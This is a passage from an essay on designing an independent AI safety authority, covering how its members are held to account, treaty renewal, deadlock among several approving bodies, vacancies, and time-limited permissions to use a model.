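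The authority's members should also be independent in their rulings but accountable for their conduct. No government or executive should be able to change a decision on a particular model. But the authority's members should have to publish their reasons where secrecy allows, declare their contacts, submit their spending to audit and explain a long series of refusals. An outside panel could review a refusal at management's request and send it back for a second vote if the reasons did not fit the evidence.

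If members can be dismissed only for misconduct, a member who is badly mistaken or far too trusting but has done nothing improper cannot be removed. The tribunal could also have the power to remove a member who repeatedly missed flaws in planted safety cases that the independent panel caught. The ombudsman would need to use enough cases to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck, and a government should not be able to request a test of a particular member.

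The treaty could expire after, say, ten years unless the member states renewed it. An authority that had abused its independence would eventually lose that independence. But the authority's members might try to please those states as the renewal vote approached, so the treaty should let those in office complete their terms under the old rules.

### Deadlock

Dividing power among several bodies makes it easier for any one of them to block a decision. If a safe model needs approval from four bodies and each independently approves it 90% of the time, all four will approve it only 66% of the time. The figure would be higher if the bodies relied on the same evidence, but they would then be less useful as checks on one another. The authority should therefore be the only body that rules on a model's safety. The others should be limited to appointments, money, complaints and the final vote on release.

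Dividing power can also leave nobody responsible. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* illustrates this with a simple model in which six people or bodies each have a 95% chance of coordinating with the next. Enforcement falls to 13% of what a single binding veto would achieve. Most of the fall comes from assuming that responsibility divides equally among the six, so the 13% is not a forecast. The model is still a good reason to name one body that must answer each question and to set it a deadline.

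Scher and colleagues try to keep their agreement flexible by limiting the number of governments that must approve a change. This makes decisions faster, but it gives each of those governments more power to obstruct. ITER's treaty, by contrast, requires every member to ratify an amendment. If members disagree about the treaty, the Council's chair can mediate for up to 60 days but can only recommend a resolution.

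Empty seats on the authority may cause the worst deadlock. The WTO's Appellate Body became unable to hear new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges for more than two years. The lab could prevent this by keeping the authority's members in office until their successors take office, and by letting the tribunal's president choose from the shortlist if the board has not done so within sixty days.

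If the authority deadlocks, whatever was happening before continues. If the lab has not yet trained the model, training does not start, which is safe unless a careless rival gets ahead. If staff are already using the model and new tests suggest that it is dangerous, it stays in use. Permission to use a model should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months. A state or an executive who wanted to keep a doubtful model in use would then have to obtain a new approval rather than just block a decision.
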